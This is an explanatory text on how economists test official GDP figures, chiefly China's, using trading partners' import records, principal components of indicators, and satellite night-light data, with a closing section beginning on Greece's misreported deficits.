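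Before relying on imports, they tested whether imports track output. For 165 countries, they calculated the correlation between import growth and GDP growth from 1990 to 2014, then compared it with a grade from A to D for the quality of each country's statistics. The correlation was nearly 0.8 in countries graded A and about 0.36 in countries graded D. It was above 0.9 for the United States, which had an A, and about 0.6 for China, which had a D. Imports should follow true activity about equally well everywhere, so the weaker correlation in D countries probably reflects bad GDP figures. The gap remained after the economists controlled for the size and income of each economy.

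One measure of China's imports adds up other countries' reported exports to mainland China and Hong Kong. It includes Hong Kong because many goods shipped there go on to the mainland, and exporters may not always record the final destination. The total is adjusted for price changes using US export prices, weighted by the kinds of goods that China and Hong Kong buy. The trade values don't come from any Chinese agency, but the weights come from Chinese and Hong Kong records.

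#### Extracting the common movement

The economists then collected 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP, electricity, rail freight, bank lending, retail sales and air passengers. They converted each into growth over the same quarter a year earlier and subtracted a slowly changing trend, leaving only the ups and downs around it. They then rescaled each series to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a series with large swings would not dominate the others.

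Each indicator combines a movement it shares with the others, which presumably comes from the economy as a whole, with noise of its own. The *first principal component* of a set of indicators is the weighted sum that varies most over time, among all sums whose squared weights add up to one. Indicators that move together reinforce one another in this sum, while unrelated noise partly cancels. For two rescaled indicators with a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component is their sum divided by √2, and it captures 90 per cent of their combined variation. In a larger set, the indicators that move most closely with the rest get the largest weights.

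Extracting a common component from the indicators removes noise but cannot remove a distortion that they all share. If officials had smoothed every series, the component would be smooth too. The import data are not used to calculate the component, so they can serve as a separate test of its accuracy.

#### Testing every combination

Fourteen indicators can form 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 different sets, from a single indicator to all 14 together. For each set Fernald and his colleagues calculated the first principal component, *A*, and estimated how well it explained import growth, *M*:

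*M* = *c* + *βA* + *γX* + error

*X* is the change in the yuan's exchange rate against the dollar. A weaker yuan makes foreign goods more expensive, which can reduce imports even when economic activity has not changed. The economists estimated the equation on data up to 2015 and then checked how well it predicted 2016 to 2018.

The second step guards against overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one period. When they put all 14 indicators into the equation separately, it matched the past very closely but predicted later imports worse than the single component did. In 93 per cent of the sets, estimates that started in 2000 predicted better than estimates that started in 2008, so the extra years of data helped even though China's economy had changed a great deal since 2000.

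Each set's score is its typical error, averaged over both periods. An equation with no indicators would have an error of roughly 1.

| Indicators used to explain import growth | Average error |
|---|---|
| Bank lending alone | 0.93 |
| GDP alone | 0.85 |
| Electricity alone | 0.68 |
| Li Keqiang's three indicators | 0.61 |
| All 14 indicators | 0.56 |
| All indicators except GDP | 0.54 |
| The best set of eight | 0.50 |

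Electricity ranked first among the single indicators, GDP ninth and lending eleventh. Banks lend more when the government wants to fight a slowdown, so lending can rise as the economy weakens. Fernald and colleagues think lending may still help compare provinces in the same year, which could explain why the studies that used night lights gave it so much weight.

The best set consists of electricity, exports, industrial production, consumer expectations, fixed-asset investment, floor space of new construction, retail sales and rail freight. The San Francisco economists named its first principal component the China Cyclical Activity Tracker. GDP is not in the best set of any size, except the one that includes every indicator. It carried some information on its own but added none to the other indicators.

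The exact number of indicators does not matter much. The best sets of five, six, seven and nine had the same rounded error as the set of eight, and the economists took the largest set that lost no accuracy. They also used the fit in 2016 to 2018 to choose the set, so those years are not an independent test of it. Their version with all 14 indicators avoids that problem and gives similar results.

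#### Growth that was too smooth

From 2008 to 2013 official GDP growth moved closely with imports, but after 2013 it hardly moved at all. Imports and the tracker both fell in 2015, when capital was flowing out of China and investors were worried about growth, and both rose well above trend by early 2017, after credit had loosened. Official GDP growth moved in the same direction, but by far too little. Using a different mix of indicators, Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy (2020), at the New York Fed, also found growth more volatile than in the official figures.

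Smoothness alone does not prove misreporting, since an office that cannot measure small service firms, for example, might assume that they grow steadily. Fernald and colleagues say they cannot tell manipulation from limited coverage, though they note that officials who adjust figures towards a target would produce this kind of smoothing.

The method also gives no direct evidence about the level of growth. Suppose that true growth in three successive years is 7, 5 and 6 per cent, and officials report 9, 7 and 8. Subtracting each series' average turns both into +1, −1 and 0, so the official figures would pass the check even though they are two points too high every year. The economists removed the trends on purpose, because trends can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as a shift towards services. They later compared the trends and found that the eight indicators had, on the whole, slowed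 no more sharply than GDP by mid-2019. Hsieh and colleagues compared GDP with tax receipts instead and concluded that official growth had been too high on average.

Imports may also be a poorer yardstick than they were in 2019. China's industrial policy aims to replace foreign goods with domestic ones, so flat imports no longer point as clearly to a weak economy. The tracker does not use new import data, but its eight indicators were chosen for a relationship with imports that may since have weakened. In the latest reading, for the last quarter of 2025, both the tracker and official GDP are below trend (Poleg, in *China CAT vs. reported GDP cycle*). This does not show whether growth was 5 per cent or 3.

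### Rival estimates for 2024 and 2025

The NBS, China's statistics bureau, reported growth of 5.0 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, in line with the government's target of "about 5 per cent" each year. Over the same period, property construction collapsed and prices fell. Analysts disagree about whether 5 per cent growth was possible.

The lowest detailed estimates come from Rhodium Group, an American research firm that has criticised Chinese statistics for a decade. Its *After the Fall* put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 per cent, and its *China's Economy* (2025) put growth in 2025 at 2.5 to 3.0 per cent. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland institute, calculated that growth in 2025 was roughly one point below the official figure, and that fourth-quarter growth was 3.3 per cent against an official 4.5. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes both BOFIT's and Rhodium's findings.

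Federal Reserve economists disagree about whether China's official figures overstate its growth. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), by Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board, found no sign of recent overstatement. Jeffrey Dawson and Hunter Clark of the New York Fed, in Liberty Street Economics' *Gauging the Strength of China's Economy in Uncertain Times* (2025), thought growth had probably been slower than reported but not nearly as weak as the pessimists claimed. They published their estimate as a chart and did not give a single overall figure.

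| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBS (official) | 5.0% | 5.0% | National accounts |
| Barcelona and colleagues | About 5% | – | Common movement in many indicators, around the official trend |
| Liberty Street Economics | Moderately below official | – | Statistical model of many monthly indicators |
| BOFIT | – | About 4% | Its own alternative calculation of GDP |
| Rhodium Group | 2.4–2.8% | 2.5–3.0% | Separate estimate for each type of spending |

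#### What falling prices can and cannot explain

Statisticians first measure GDP in current prices (nominal GDP) and then remove price changes with an index called the GDP deflator. For small changes,

real growth ≈ nominal growth − growth in the deflator

Real growth is higher than nominal growth when the deflator falls. According to The Economist's *China meets its official growth target. Not everyone is convinced*, nominal growth in 2024 was among the weakest since the 1970s, and the official real growth figure of 5 per cent implies that prices across the economy fell by more than 0.7 per cent. So the economy grew by a little over 4 per cent in current prices.

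If the nominal figure is right but prices were flat, real growth was a little over 4 per cent. Consumer prices rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to November 2024, so flat prices are a reasonable assumption. That assumption would explain less than a percentage point of overstatement, about a third of the gap between the NBS and Rhodium estimates.

Some Chinese economists think that prices fell further than the official indexes show. Rhodium cites a calculation by economists associated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum that consumer prices fell by about 2 per cent over three years. For a given nominal GDP, deeper deflation means higher real growth. If prices across the economy had fallen by 2 per cent in 2024 and official nominal GDP were correct, real growth would have exceeded 6 per cent. Hardly anyone believes growth was that high, so a critic who thinks the official indexes understate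 deflation must also think that nominal GDP is too high.

Rhodium thinks China's official figures overstate growth, and it cites deflation as evidence. Prices fall for years when firms can produce much more than people want to buy, and Rhodium says no economy in history has grown by 5 per cent in real terms through years of persistent deflation. Deflation alone does not show what the true growth rate is, so Rhodium estimates each type of spending separately.

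#### The missing fall in investment

Late in 2024 Rhodium set its own estimates for that year beside what it expected the official data to show, in percentage points of growth:

| Type of spending | Official data, as expected | Rhodium's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.3 to 1.5 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Household consumption | Slightly above 2 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Government consumption | No separate quarterly figure | About 0.2 |
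| Net exports | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |

Net exports are the only component of GDP that foreign customs records can check, and the only one on which Rhodium and the NBS agree. Most of the gap between their growth estimates comes from investment. Rhodium doubted that investment had grown in 2024, because housing starts fell by 23 per cent, cement output by 10 per cent and private investment, even by the official figures, by 0.4 per cent.

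The official investment figures became harder to reconcile in 2025. Fixed-asset investment, a monthly series that the NBS also publishes, fell by 8 per cent year on year in the third quarter, but the investment component of GDP still added 0.9 percentage points to growth. The two measures differ in how they count land sales, second-hand equipment and stocks of unsold goods, but Rhodium doubts that these differences explain the gap. The NBS explained why fixed-asset investment had fallen, but not why the fall was missing from GDP.

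This is the strongest evidence against the official figure because it comes from two official series that contradict each other, but it does not show which series is wrong. Rhodium says the monthly data fell so fast that their reliability is doubtful. If some local governments had stopped padding their investment reports by then, part of the 8 per cent fall was a correction of earlier padding, like the apparent collapse in Baotou's revenue. Others apparently had not stopped, since in December 2025 *People's Daily* quoted President Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop inflating growth.

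Errors of a few percentage points a year also add up. Rhodium estimates that the economy shrank in 2022, when the NBS reported growth of 3 per cent, and grew by at most 2 per cent in 2023, when the NBS reported 5.2 per cent. Over four years, such gaps leave Rhodium's figure for real GDP about 11 per cent below the official level, so a mistake in one year's estimate would also affect its figure for the size of the economy today.

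#### The case for 5 per cent

Barcelona and colleagues built their indicator much as the San Francisco economists did, from the common movement in a large set of series such as industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' exports to China. Its results for the years before the pandemic fit the familiar complaint that official growth is too smooth. Their measure of growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate barely moved. From the first quarter of 2020 the two measures moved together, and both were near 5 per cent at the end of 2024.

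They give economic reasons too. Industrial production was back at or above its pre-pandemic trend. Net exports contributed more to growth in 2020 to 2024 than in any other five-year period since the global financial crisis, and factories invested heavily while builders cut back. Consumption was weak, as the critics say, but foreign demand and manufacturing made up for it. On this account, deflation and fast growth can coexist because China was producing more than its own people bought and selling the surplus abroad at falling prices.

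However, much of the agreement comes from an assumption. The economists take the long-run trend from official GDP and use the other indicators only to estimate movements around it, so their measure would include any overstatement that was the same size every year. A sudden overstatement should show up until the trend adjusts to it, and Rhodium claims that a large one began after 2021. The finding is therefore some evidence against Rhodium's claim, but it cannot rule out a long-standing error of about a percentage point.

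Kruger uses Li Keqiang's method to defend the official figure. Yicai Global's *Is China’s Five Percent GDP Growth Credible?* presents his updated version of the three indicators and his estimate of 5 per cent growth for 2024. In Yicai Global's *Can We Really Believe China’s GDP Numbers?* he estimated how quarterly GDP growth moved with imports, exports and a survey of private service firms from 2012 to 2023. Because he fitted that relationship to official GDP, its predictions will more or less match the official average over the whole period by construction. It put growth from 2012 to 2017 below the official rate and can show that individual quarters look odd, but like the Board's indicator it cannot test the official average.

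The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also bases its forecasts on the official data, so they are not independent evidence of China's growth. Chinese officials nevertheless cite them as confirmation that the economy is on track.

Most of this evidence is compatible with BOFIT's calculation that official figures overstated 2025 growth by about one percentage point. The gap exceeds two points only if Rhodium is right about investment, where the official series conflict and no foreign record can be used to determine which is correct.

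Growth forecasts for 2026 differ by as much. The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025* gives Rhodium's forecast as 1 to 2.5 per cent and the IMF's as 4.5 per cent. Rhodium expected investment to keep falling, household consumption to add at most 1.5 points to growth, and net exports to add 1 to 1.5 points. It considered exports the most important uncertainty.

### Why the figure stays at 5 per cent

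Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that Beijing is unlikely to keep a secret set of accurate accounts, because compiling national accounts is too laborious to do twice. On this view, the leaders probably know that growth is slower than reported, but not by how much. If so, they could not correct the figure quickly even if they wanted to.

The Chinese authorities also have reasons not to report slower growth. Local officials take their priorities from the growth target, and cutting it even from 5 to 4 per cent would change how hard they push for output and jobs. Fast growth also attracts foreign investment and strengthens China's bargaining position. Rhodium expects that an admission of slow growth would lead foreign companies to move supply chains elsewhere and governments to press harder in negotiations. Rhodium has a stake in this argument because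 it sells analysis of China and has long argued that the figures are wrong. But China's representative at the IMF has publicly asked the Fund's staff for more "reasonable" growth forecasts and linked them to confidence in the economy.

### Data that outsiders can no longer see

Some of the figures that would settle these arguments have never been available. The NBS publishes no price-adjusted levels for the spending components of GDP, so Rhodium has to reconstruct them from nominal values and price indexes it chooses. Barcelona and colleagues, who reach the opposite conclusion about growth, also complain that the spending data appear only once a year and in very broad categories.

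Other series stopped after they became embarrassing. In August 2023 the NBS suspended its unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, which had reached a record 21.3 per cent in June. The bureau announced the suspension itself and said its method needed improvement. In January 2024 it began publishing a new, much lower rate that excluded students and so can't be compared directly with the old one.

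In late 2025 private companies that track home sales stopped publishing some of their monthly figures. Press reports said that the authorities had told them to stop, which is weaker evidence than the bureau's own announcement about youth unemployment. The private figures were a way to check the property data that the NBS still publishes.

Individual economists have fallen silent as well. At a panel in Washington in December 2024, Gao Shanwen, then chief economist at SDIC Securities, said that nobody knew China's true growth rate. *The problem with China's unreliable data* (Hale, 2025) reports that his "own speculation" was an average of around 2 per cent over the previous two or three years. By January he no longer held the job. *The Economist* reported that his account on WeChat, China's main social network, had been blocked, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had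 also banned him from public speaking.

All eight series in the San Francisco tracker come from Chinese bodies, so Beijing could disable it by withdrawing a few of them. The trade records that Fernald and colleagues used as a benchmark come from China's trading partners and remain available.

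## Night lights seen from satellites as a check on GDP

Trading partners' records provide a check only on cross-border trade. Night lights provide a cruder check on much of the rest of the economy. Shops, roads, ports and homes need light in the evening, and people generally use more of it as they grow richer. American military satellites have recorded that light over almost every inhabited place since the 1970s, and other governments cannot edit the images or stop their publication.

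### What the satellites record

The US Air Force designed the sensors of its Defense Meteorological Satellite Program to detect clouds by moonlight, but they also picked up the lights of towns. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil appear to have been the first economists to use the data to measure real income growth, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012). Turning the images into a yearly figure takes four steps.

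1. The satellites pass over every place each night between 8.30 and 10 pm local time. US government scientists discard the nights when cloud hid the ground or when something other than lamps lit it, such as a bright moon, a late summer sunset, the northern lights or a forest fire.
2. For each cell of a grid, they average the nights that remain, about 39 a year. A cell covers 0.86 square kilometres at the equator.
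3. Each cell gets a whole number from 0, for no light, to 63, the top of the scale.
4. Economists add up or average the cells of a country or province.

If a province has 1,000 cells with a reading of 10 and 100 cells with a reading of 40, its total is 14,000. If the total is 14,700 the next year, its lights have grown by 5 per cent.

Henderson and his colleagues recommend using the growth of lights, because the level also depends on habits, such as whether a country lights its motorways. A habit that stays the same cancels out of the growth rate. Lights also cover places where other data are missing. Many poor countries publish no figures on electricity use, and few countries publish GDP for cities.

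### Combining lights with official growth

Henderson and his colleagues wanted to correct honest errors more than to detect manipulation. Such errors can be large. Between the 2002 and 2006 editions of the Penn World Table, a standard compilation of countries' incomes, the estimate of a country's average growth from 1970 to 1999 typically changed by 1.1 percentage points a year, when growth itself averaged only 1.56 per cent. Only five of the ten slowest-growing African economies in one edition were among the ten slowest in the other.

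Across countries between 1992 and 2008, a 1 per cent rise in lights went with a rise of about 0.3 per cent in measured GDP. Henderson and his colleagues also estimated that a 1 per cent rise in true GDP increases lights by slightly more than 1 per cent. These results seem to conflict, because if lights grow about as fast as output, 10 per cent more light should mean nearly 10 per cent more output, not 3.

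Noise explains the difference. In the notation of the model of proxies, *P* = *bT* + *u*, the best prediction of true growth from lights uses the multiplier

(share of the variation in *P* that comes from *T*) ÷ *b*

With *b* near 1 and a multiplier of 0.3, output accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in lights growth. The other 70 per cent or so is unrelated to output, so an analyst who sees a sudden jump in brightness should discount most of it.

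The estimate that Henderson and his colleagues propose is a weighted average:

best estimate = *w* × official growth + (1 − *w*) × growth predicted from lights

If the two errors are unrelated, the weight that makes the estimate most accurate is

*w* = *L* / (*L* + *N*)

where *N* is the variance of the error in the official figure and *L* the variance of the error in the prediction from lights. When each is typically wrong by two points, *w* is one half. When the official figure is typically wrong by only one point, *w* is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For the countries with the weakest statistical offices, Henderson and his colleagues put roughly equal weights on the two, and their estimates differ from official growth by up to three points a year.

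Nobody observes *N*, so its value has to come from an assumption about how much error the official data contain. In a VoxEU column on the 2009 version of the work, the three economists assumed that error made up a quarter of the variation in official growth figures for the worst-graded countries.

| Average growth a year, 1992–2003 | Official | Predicted from lights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
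| Democratic Republic of Congo | −2.6% | 2.4% | 0.08% |
| Myanmar | 8.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The Congo row implies a weight of about 0.46 on the official figure. The same weight would give Myanmar 5.8 per cent, so its printed figure of 4.6 may be a misprint.

Night lights raise some estimates of GDP growth and lower others. For Burundi, official data showed GDP shrinking by 0.3 per cent a year, while the satellite data implied growth of 2.9 per cent, according to *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013). Unregistered business may explain the gap, since statisticians in poor countries miss a lot of it and a government has little reason to report a false recession. Myanmar's military rulers did have an obvious reason to exaggerate growth. Henderson and his colleagues raised the possibility that they had done so, but only in one sentence.

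Their formula is not suited to manipulated statistics because it treats the error in official figures as random. If a government deliberately adds three percentage points to its growth rate every year, an equally weighted average of the official rate and the rate estimated from night lights is still one and a half points too high.

### Do autocracies report more growth for the same light?

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for deliberate overstatement by comparing kinds of government. Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and the Freedom in the World index, in which the American organisation Freedom House grades countries' political rights and civil liberties. His basic equation is

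ln(GDP) = *β* ln(lights) + *γ* autocracy + *δ* [ln(lights) × autocracy] + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as a lasting preference for less street lighting. The year effect removes anything that changes the readings everywhere at once, such as a new satellite. The *γ* term allows GDP at a given brightness to be higher or lower under an autocracy. The coefficient *δ* measures how much more GDP growth a less free country reports for the same growth in lights. Martinez assumes that *δ* would be zero if nobody manipulated the figures.

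Suppose lights grow by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy, and the elasticity of reported GDP to lights is 0.20 in the democracy and 0.27 in the autocracy. The democracy then reports growth of 2.0 per cent and the autocracy 2.7 per cent. If the democracy reports honestly, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35 per cent, which is about what Martinez's main estimate finds for autocracies' yearly growth. The university's Becker Friedman Institute likewise describes true growth of 2 per cent appearing as 2.7.

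Dividing reported growth by 1.35 corrects the overstatement, so reported growth of 6 per cent becomes about 4.4 per cent. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 6 per cent becomes 3.2 times as large (1.06²⁰), and one growing at 4.4 per cent becomes 2.4 times as large (1.044²⁰). The actual economy ends up about a quarter smaller than the reported one.

The correction also changes which countries seem to have grown fastest. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that democracies hold five of the top 20 places for growth between 1992 and 2013 in the official data, and ten after his adjustment.

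The 35 per cent figure is less settled than headlines suggested. Martinez's 2017 draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, covered 179 countries up to 2008 and estimated that the most autocratic regimes overstated GDP growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. At those factors, reported growth of 6 per cent would mean actual growth of 4.6 to 5.2 per cent.

#### Tests of the motive

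The elasticity could differ between autocracies and democracies for reasons other than manipulation, so Martinez tested whether the gap grows when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In the draft, the gap was larger in years when lights suggested the economy was doing badly and in the year before an election.

Eligibility for foreign aid provided a sharper test. The World Bank's International Development Association gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose income per head is below a threshold, so governments that want this aid have a reason to look poor. Among countries that were eligible at the start, the excess appeared only after they had crossed the threshold and no longer had that reason.

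He then split GDP into its parts. Autocracies showed an excess in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on what the government tells them. They showed none in exports, imports or private consumption. Trading partners keep their own records of trade, and household surveys provide some check on consumption. Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern within China, where provincial investment figures were badly inflated but consumption figures agreed with the national ones.

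The result on investment has another possible explanation. If a government builds apartment blocks and conference centres that stay empty, its statisticians can honestly count the construction in GDP while the buildings stay dark. Martinez found that changes in the composition of GDP do not explain the gap between autocracies and democracies. To explain his other results, empty buildings would also have to become more common before elections and after a country lost its cheap loans.

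Outside scrutiny seems to matter. The draft reports no excess among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on the quality and availability of statistics for governments that want to borrow on world markets. But governments with honest figures may be the most willing to sign, so the standard may not be why their figures are honest.

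### Lights as a referee between Chinese indicators

In the draft, China was among the countries with the largest excess. Its reported economy grew more than 3.3-fold between 1992 and 2008, and Martinez's correction reduced that to slightly under 2.5-fold. Yet Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) used the same satellites and concluded that China's growth may be understated. Their paper, *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, is the study that reweighted the three components of the Li Keqiang index.

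They used lights, which they called an "impartial referee", to judge how well other indicators measure output. Bank loans, electricity and rail freight each follow true output with some error. Those errors come from firms and statistical offices, while the errors in lights come from weather and ageing satellites, so the two should be unrelated. If so, an indicator can help predict lights only to the extent that it follows true output, and the coefficients in that prediction are proportional to the best weights for combining the indicators.

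Clark and colleagues estimated those coefficients from 27 provinces or groups of provinces between 2004 and 2013, with province and year effects. Loans had a much larger coefficient than electricity or rail freight. Adding provincial GDP to the equation changed little, which suggests that GDP contained almost no information beyond the other three measures.

Because lamps run on electricity, errors in the lights and electricity measures are probably related, although the calculation assumed they were not. Clark and colleagues recalculated the weights with a weaker link between lights and electricity, and in the extreme case with none. Loans remained important.

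Clark and colleagues then applied the weights to China's national growth rates for loans, electricity and freight. At the end of 2015 the financial press was predicting a "hard landing", and private indices put third-quarter growth between 3 and 5.5 per cent, compared with an official 6.9. They estimated that growth in the last quarter was slightly above the official rate, with a margin of error that excluded a sharp slowdown. Freight and electricity had fallen in 2015, but loans, which had most of the weight, had not.

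That is also the weakest part of the argument. Lending did badly in the tests by Fernald and colleagues, who thought it more useful for comparing provinces in the same year than for following the whole country through a slowdown. Clark and colleagues chose their weights using such comparisons between provinces.

### How the same images support both verdicts

The two studies differ in where they take their standard of honest growth from.

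| | Martinez | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What lights are compared with | Reported GDP | Loans, electricity and rail freight |
| Places compared | Countries | Chinese provinces |
| What sets the scale | The elasticity in democracies | China's own official growth up to 2012 |
| What the method can find | A steady exaggeration | A break from the earlier pattern |

The provincial equation gives only the relative weights of the indicators. Clark and colleagues converted their index into a growth rate by fitting it to official GDP growth up to 2012, so any exaggeration in the official figures for those years carried over into the conversion.

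Suppose China had always multiplied its true growth by 1.35 in its official figures. In a year when true growth was 5.2 per cent, an index fitted to those earlier figures would show 1.35 × 5.2, or 7.0 per cent. If the government reported 6.9, growth would look slightly understated against the index. A comparison with democracies would show that the government had overstated growth by 1.7 points, so the two studies could disagree without either making an arithmetic mistake.

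Clark and colleagues' satellite data end in 2013, so they did not use lights to observe 2015, the year they were arguing about. Their year effects also remove any movement that all the provinces shared. Their paper is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015, if loans deserve as much weight as it gives them, but it provides almost no evidence about long-run average growth. Martinez's study does bear on average growth, but its figure for China is an inference from autocracies in general.

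### Sensors and lamps

The brightness scale stops at 63, so a city centre already at 63 cannot get brighter in the data. Only 0.1 per cent of cells are at the limit, but they are mostly in rich and densely built places. Sensors also drift as they age, and operators changed the sensors' sensitivity without recording it. Henderson and his colleagues used year effects to remove shifts that affect every country alike. Martinez checked that changes of satellite and the cap at 63 did not account for his result.

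Blurring is harder to deal with. The grid cells are smaller than one square kilometre, but the sensor collected light from an area of about 25 square kilometres, and light spills from bright places into dark neighbours. Zhang, Gibson and Deng (2022) show that these errors make regions look more equal in the old data than in GDP figures or data from newer satellites.

*Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) critically reviews economists' work with night lights. It finds that when brightness in a newer NASA product rises by 1 per cent, the old readings rise by only 0.28 per cent. Land below ten metres in elevation is about 86 per cent brighter than other land in the NASA data, but only about 20 per cent brighter in the old data. The review argues that economists have misunderstood how coarse the old images are, and more than 40 per cent of the economics papers it surveyed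 cited no remote sensing research.

Henderson and his colleagues had made a similar comparison and found a nearly one-for-one relation. But they compared against data from an experiment with altered settings on one of the same satellites, so those data probably had the same blur.

Blurring in satellite images distorts estimates for small areas more than for large ones. Across a whole country, much of the light that spills out of one cell lands in another cell of the same country. In a single city or county, blurring can hide part of a real boom and make the local government look as if it exaggerated its GDP. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), which measures GDP manipulation by cities, also uses ranks to reduce its dependence on exact brightness. It ranks cities each year by reported GDP and by light, and looks for those that rank much higher on GDP than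 on light.

Newer satellites carrying an instrument called VIIRS have produced sharper images since April 2012. Jhamb, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding light on development*, tested a series that joins the old and new data, which is necessary to follow growth across the change of satellites. Joining the data requires estimating how one sensor's readings convert to the other's, and an error in that estimate would look like a jump or a fall in growth.

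Cities have also been replacing orange sodium street lights with white light-emitting diodes (LEDs). The VIIRS sensor does not detect the blue part of LED light, and the new lamps often send less light upwards, so a city can look dimmer from space after it improves its street lighting. Year effects remove this dimming only if all countries switch at the same pace. A country that switches quickly will seem to be exaggerating its growth. Martinez's data end in 2013, before most cities had converted, so the problem hardly affects his estimate, but it will affect any repeat of the study on later years.

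### Differences between economies

Satellites detect light from open spaces such as roads and car parks more easily than light inside buildings. *Using night time lights to find regional inequality in India* points out that they therefore miss much indoor work and cannot distinguish an office of engineers from a block of flats. Large cities and manufacturing towns often produce far more than their brightness suggests. *ReGNL* (2022) cites research by Bickenbach and colleagues in which the relation between lights growth and GDP growth varied significantly by region, which is a serious problem for estimates that apply one elasticity everywhere.

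Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) argued in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* that if the elasticity between night lights and GDP differs across countries, for reasons such as latitude or access to electricity, an analyst who assumes a single elasticity will find manipulation too easily. They raised this objection to Martinez's draft and to an earlier paper by Magee and Doces, which had estimated that autocracies overstate growth by about one percentage point. When Chan and colleagues gave each of 132 countries its own elasticity, they got markedly smaller estimates.

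This correction can hide real manipulation. If a government always multiplies its growth by 1.35, its reported GDP will rise 1.35 times as much as its true GDP for a given increase in light. An analyst who estimates a separate elasticity for that country will treat the exaggeration as a feature of its economy and adjust for it. Economists will therefore find too much manipulation if they use a single elasticity for all countries and too little if they estimate one for each, and they cannot determine from lights alone how much of the difference between two countries is due to manipulation.

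The problem affects Martinez's tests of motive less, because they measure how the excess changes with time and circumstance, and a country's latitude does not change in the year before an election. He also checked whether the shares of different industries, urbanisation, access to electricity or the quality of the statistical office could account for his result, and none did.

Chan and colleagues found that when reported growth exceeded the growth implied by lights by 1 per cent, the share of people who intended to vote for the government later rose by about half a percentage point. They found this pattern only in democracies, where votes matter, and read it as evidence that democratic governments also benefit from manipulating growth figures. A similar pattern would appear if real growth in services or other unlit activity had made the government more popular, so the evidence is suggestive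 at best.

### Noise

Lights are a weak check on GDP for a single country in a single year. If only 30 per cent of the variation in lights growth reflects output, a prediction of output growth based on lights has a typical error about 84 per cent as large as that of a guess made without them. Averaging over a decade or a group of countries removes some of the noise.

Night lights add almost nothing where official statistics are good. *Predicting economic activity using atmospheric nitrogen dioxide (NO2) satellite data* (2025) lists this among the reasons to look for alternatives, and tests nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning fuel, as an alternative in Japan.

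Noise can also make accurate GDP figures look exaggerated. The multiplier of 0.3 pulls every prediction towards the average, because most unusual changes in brightness are accidental. If a country's true growth and its growth in lights are both ten points above average, the predicted growth will be only three points above average. So an analyst who compares the official figures of the fastest-growing economies with lights will nearly always find that they seem exaggerated.

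The same effect could distort a comparison between types of government. If true growth varies more among autocracies, as economists have often found, more of the variation in their lights reflects true growth, and their reported GDP will rise more with lights even if every government is honest. If true growth accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in lights, doubling its variance raises that share to about 46 per cent. The elasticity would then be about 50 per cent larger, a bigger difference than Martinez's entire effect. The test based on aid is the best defence against this objection, because there is no obvious reason for growth to become more variable when a country crosses the World Bank's threshold. The result on investment helps less, since investment is the most volatile part of GDP anyway.

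Replication has so far checked Martinez's calculations but not his interpretation. An automated re-run of his code on his own data, published online as *Martinez (2022)*, gave 0.0216 for the coefficient on the interaction between lights and autocracy, compared with 0.022 in the article. Repeating the analysis with data from the newer satellites for years after 2013, adjusting for LEDs, would settle more.

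### Could a government game the lights?

Martinez's draft calls night lights immune to manipulation. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the finished article calls them "largely immune", which is more accurate because any government can install more lamps.

At an elasticity of 0.3, a government that wanted to add one percentage point to a growth estimate based on lights would need to increase its measured brightness by about 3.3 per cent. After ten years of doing this, it would need nearly 40 per cent more light than it would otherwise have had. The extra lights would have to stay on all year, because the yearly figure averages many nights and the government could not know in advance which ones would be cloudy.

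Inflating night lights would be expensive for a rich country but cheaper for a poor one, because much of a poor country is dark and a few hundred kilometres of lit highway could noticeably raise the national total. Street lamps also cost far less than the factories whose output they would be used to fake. A county government could do this even more easily. If Beijing began to rank counties by brightness, as Yunnan has ranked them by industrial growth, officials would have a reason to light empty roads. VIIRS satellites make this easier because they pass over at about half past one in the morning, when shops and offices have closed and street lighting makes up more of the light they detect.

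If a government installed extra lamps to inflate its night-light readings, electricity data would not expose it. The lamps would also raise power use, so the two measures would seem to confirm each other. Trade records and tax receipts would not rise.

No government is known to have added lighting to raise satellite-based estimates of its GDP, and so far none has had much reason to, because no promotions, loans or treaty limits depend on brightness.

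## Greece's misreported deficits

Greece twice had to admit that its government deficits, the amounts by which yearly spending exceeded revenue, had been much larger than it reported. European statisticians had doubted its figures for years, but they had no right to inspect the accounts behind them. Those accounts were essential because a deficit leaves almost no outside evidence, unlike output, which can be checked against light, freight and foreign customs records.

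### What depended on the figure

Countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to bring their deficit down to about 3 per cent of GDP. In May 2000 an official assessment put the Greek deficit for 1999 at 1.6 per cent, and Greece joined at the start of 2001. Later corrections raised the 1999 figure to 5.8 per cent, according to *The Greek data crises* (Andersen 2020). The deficit had not been below 4 per cent in any year since 1995, so Greece never met the condition.

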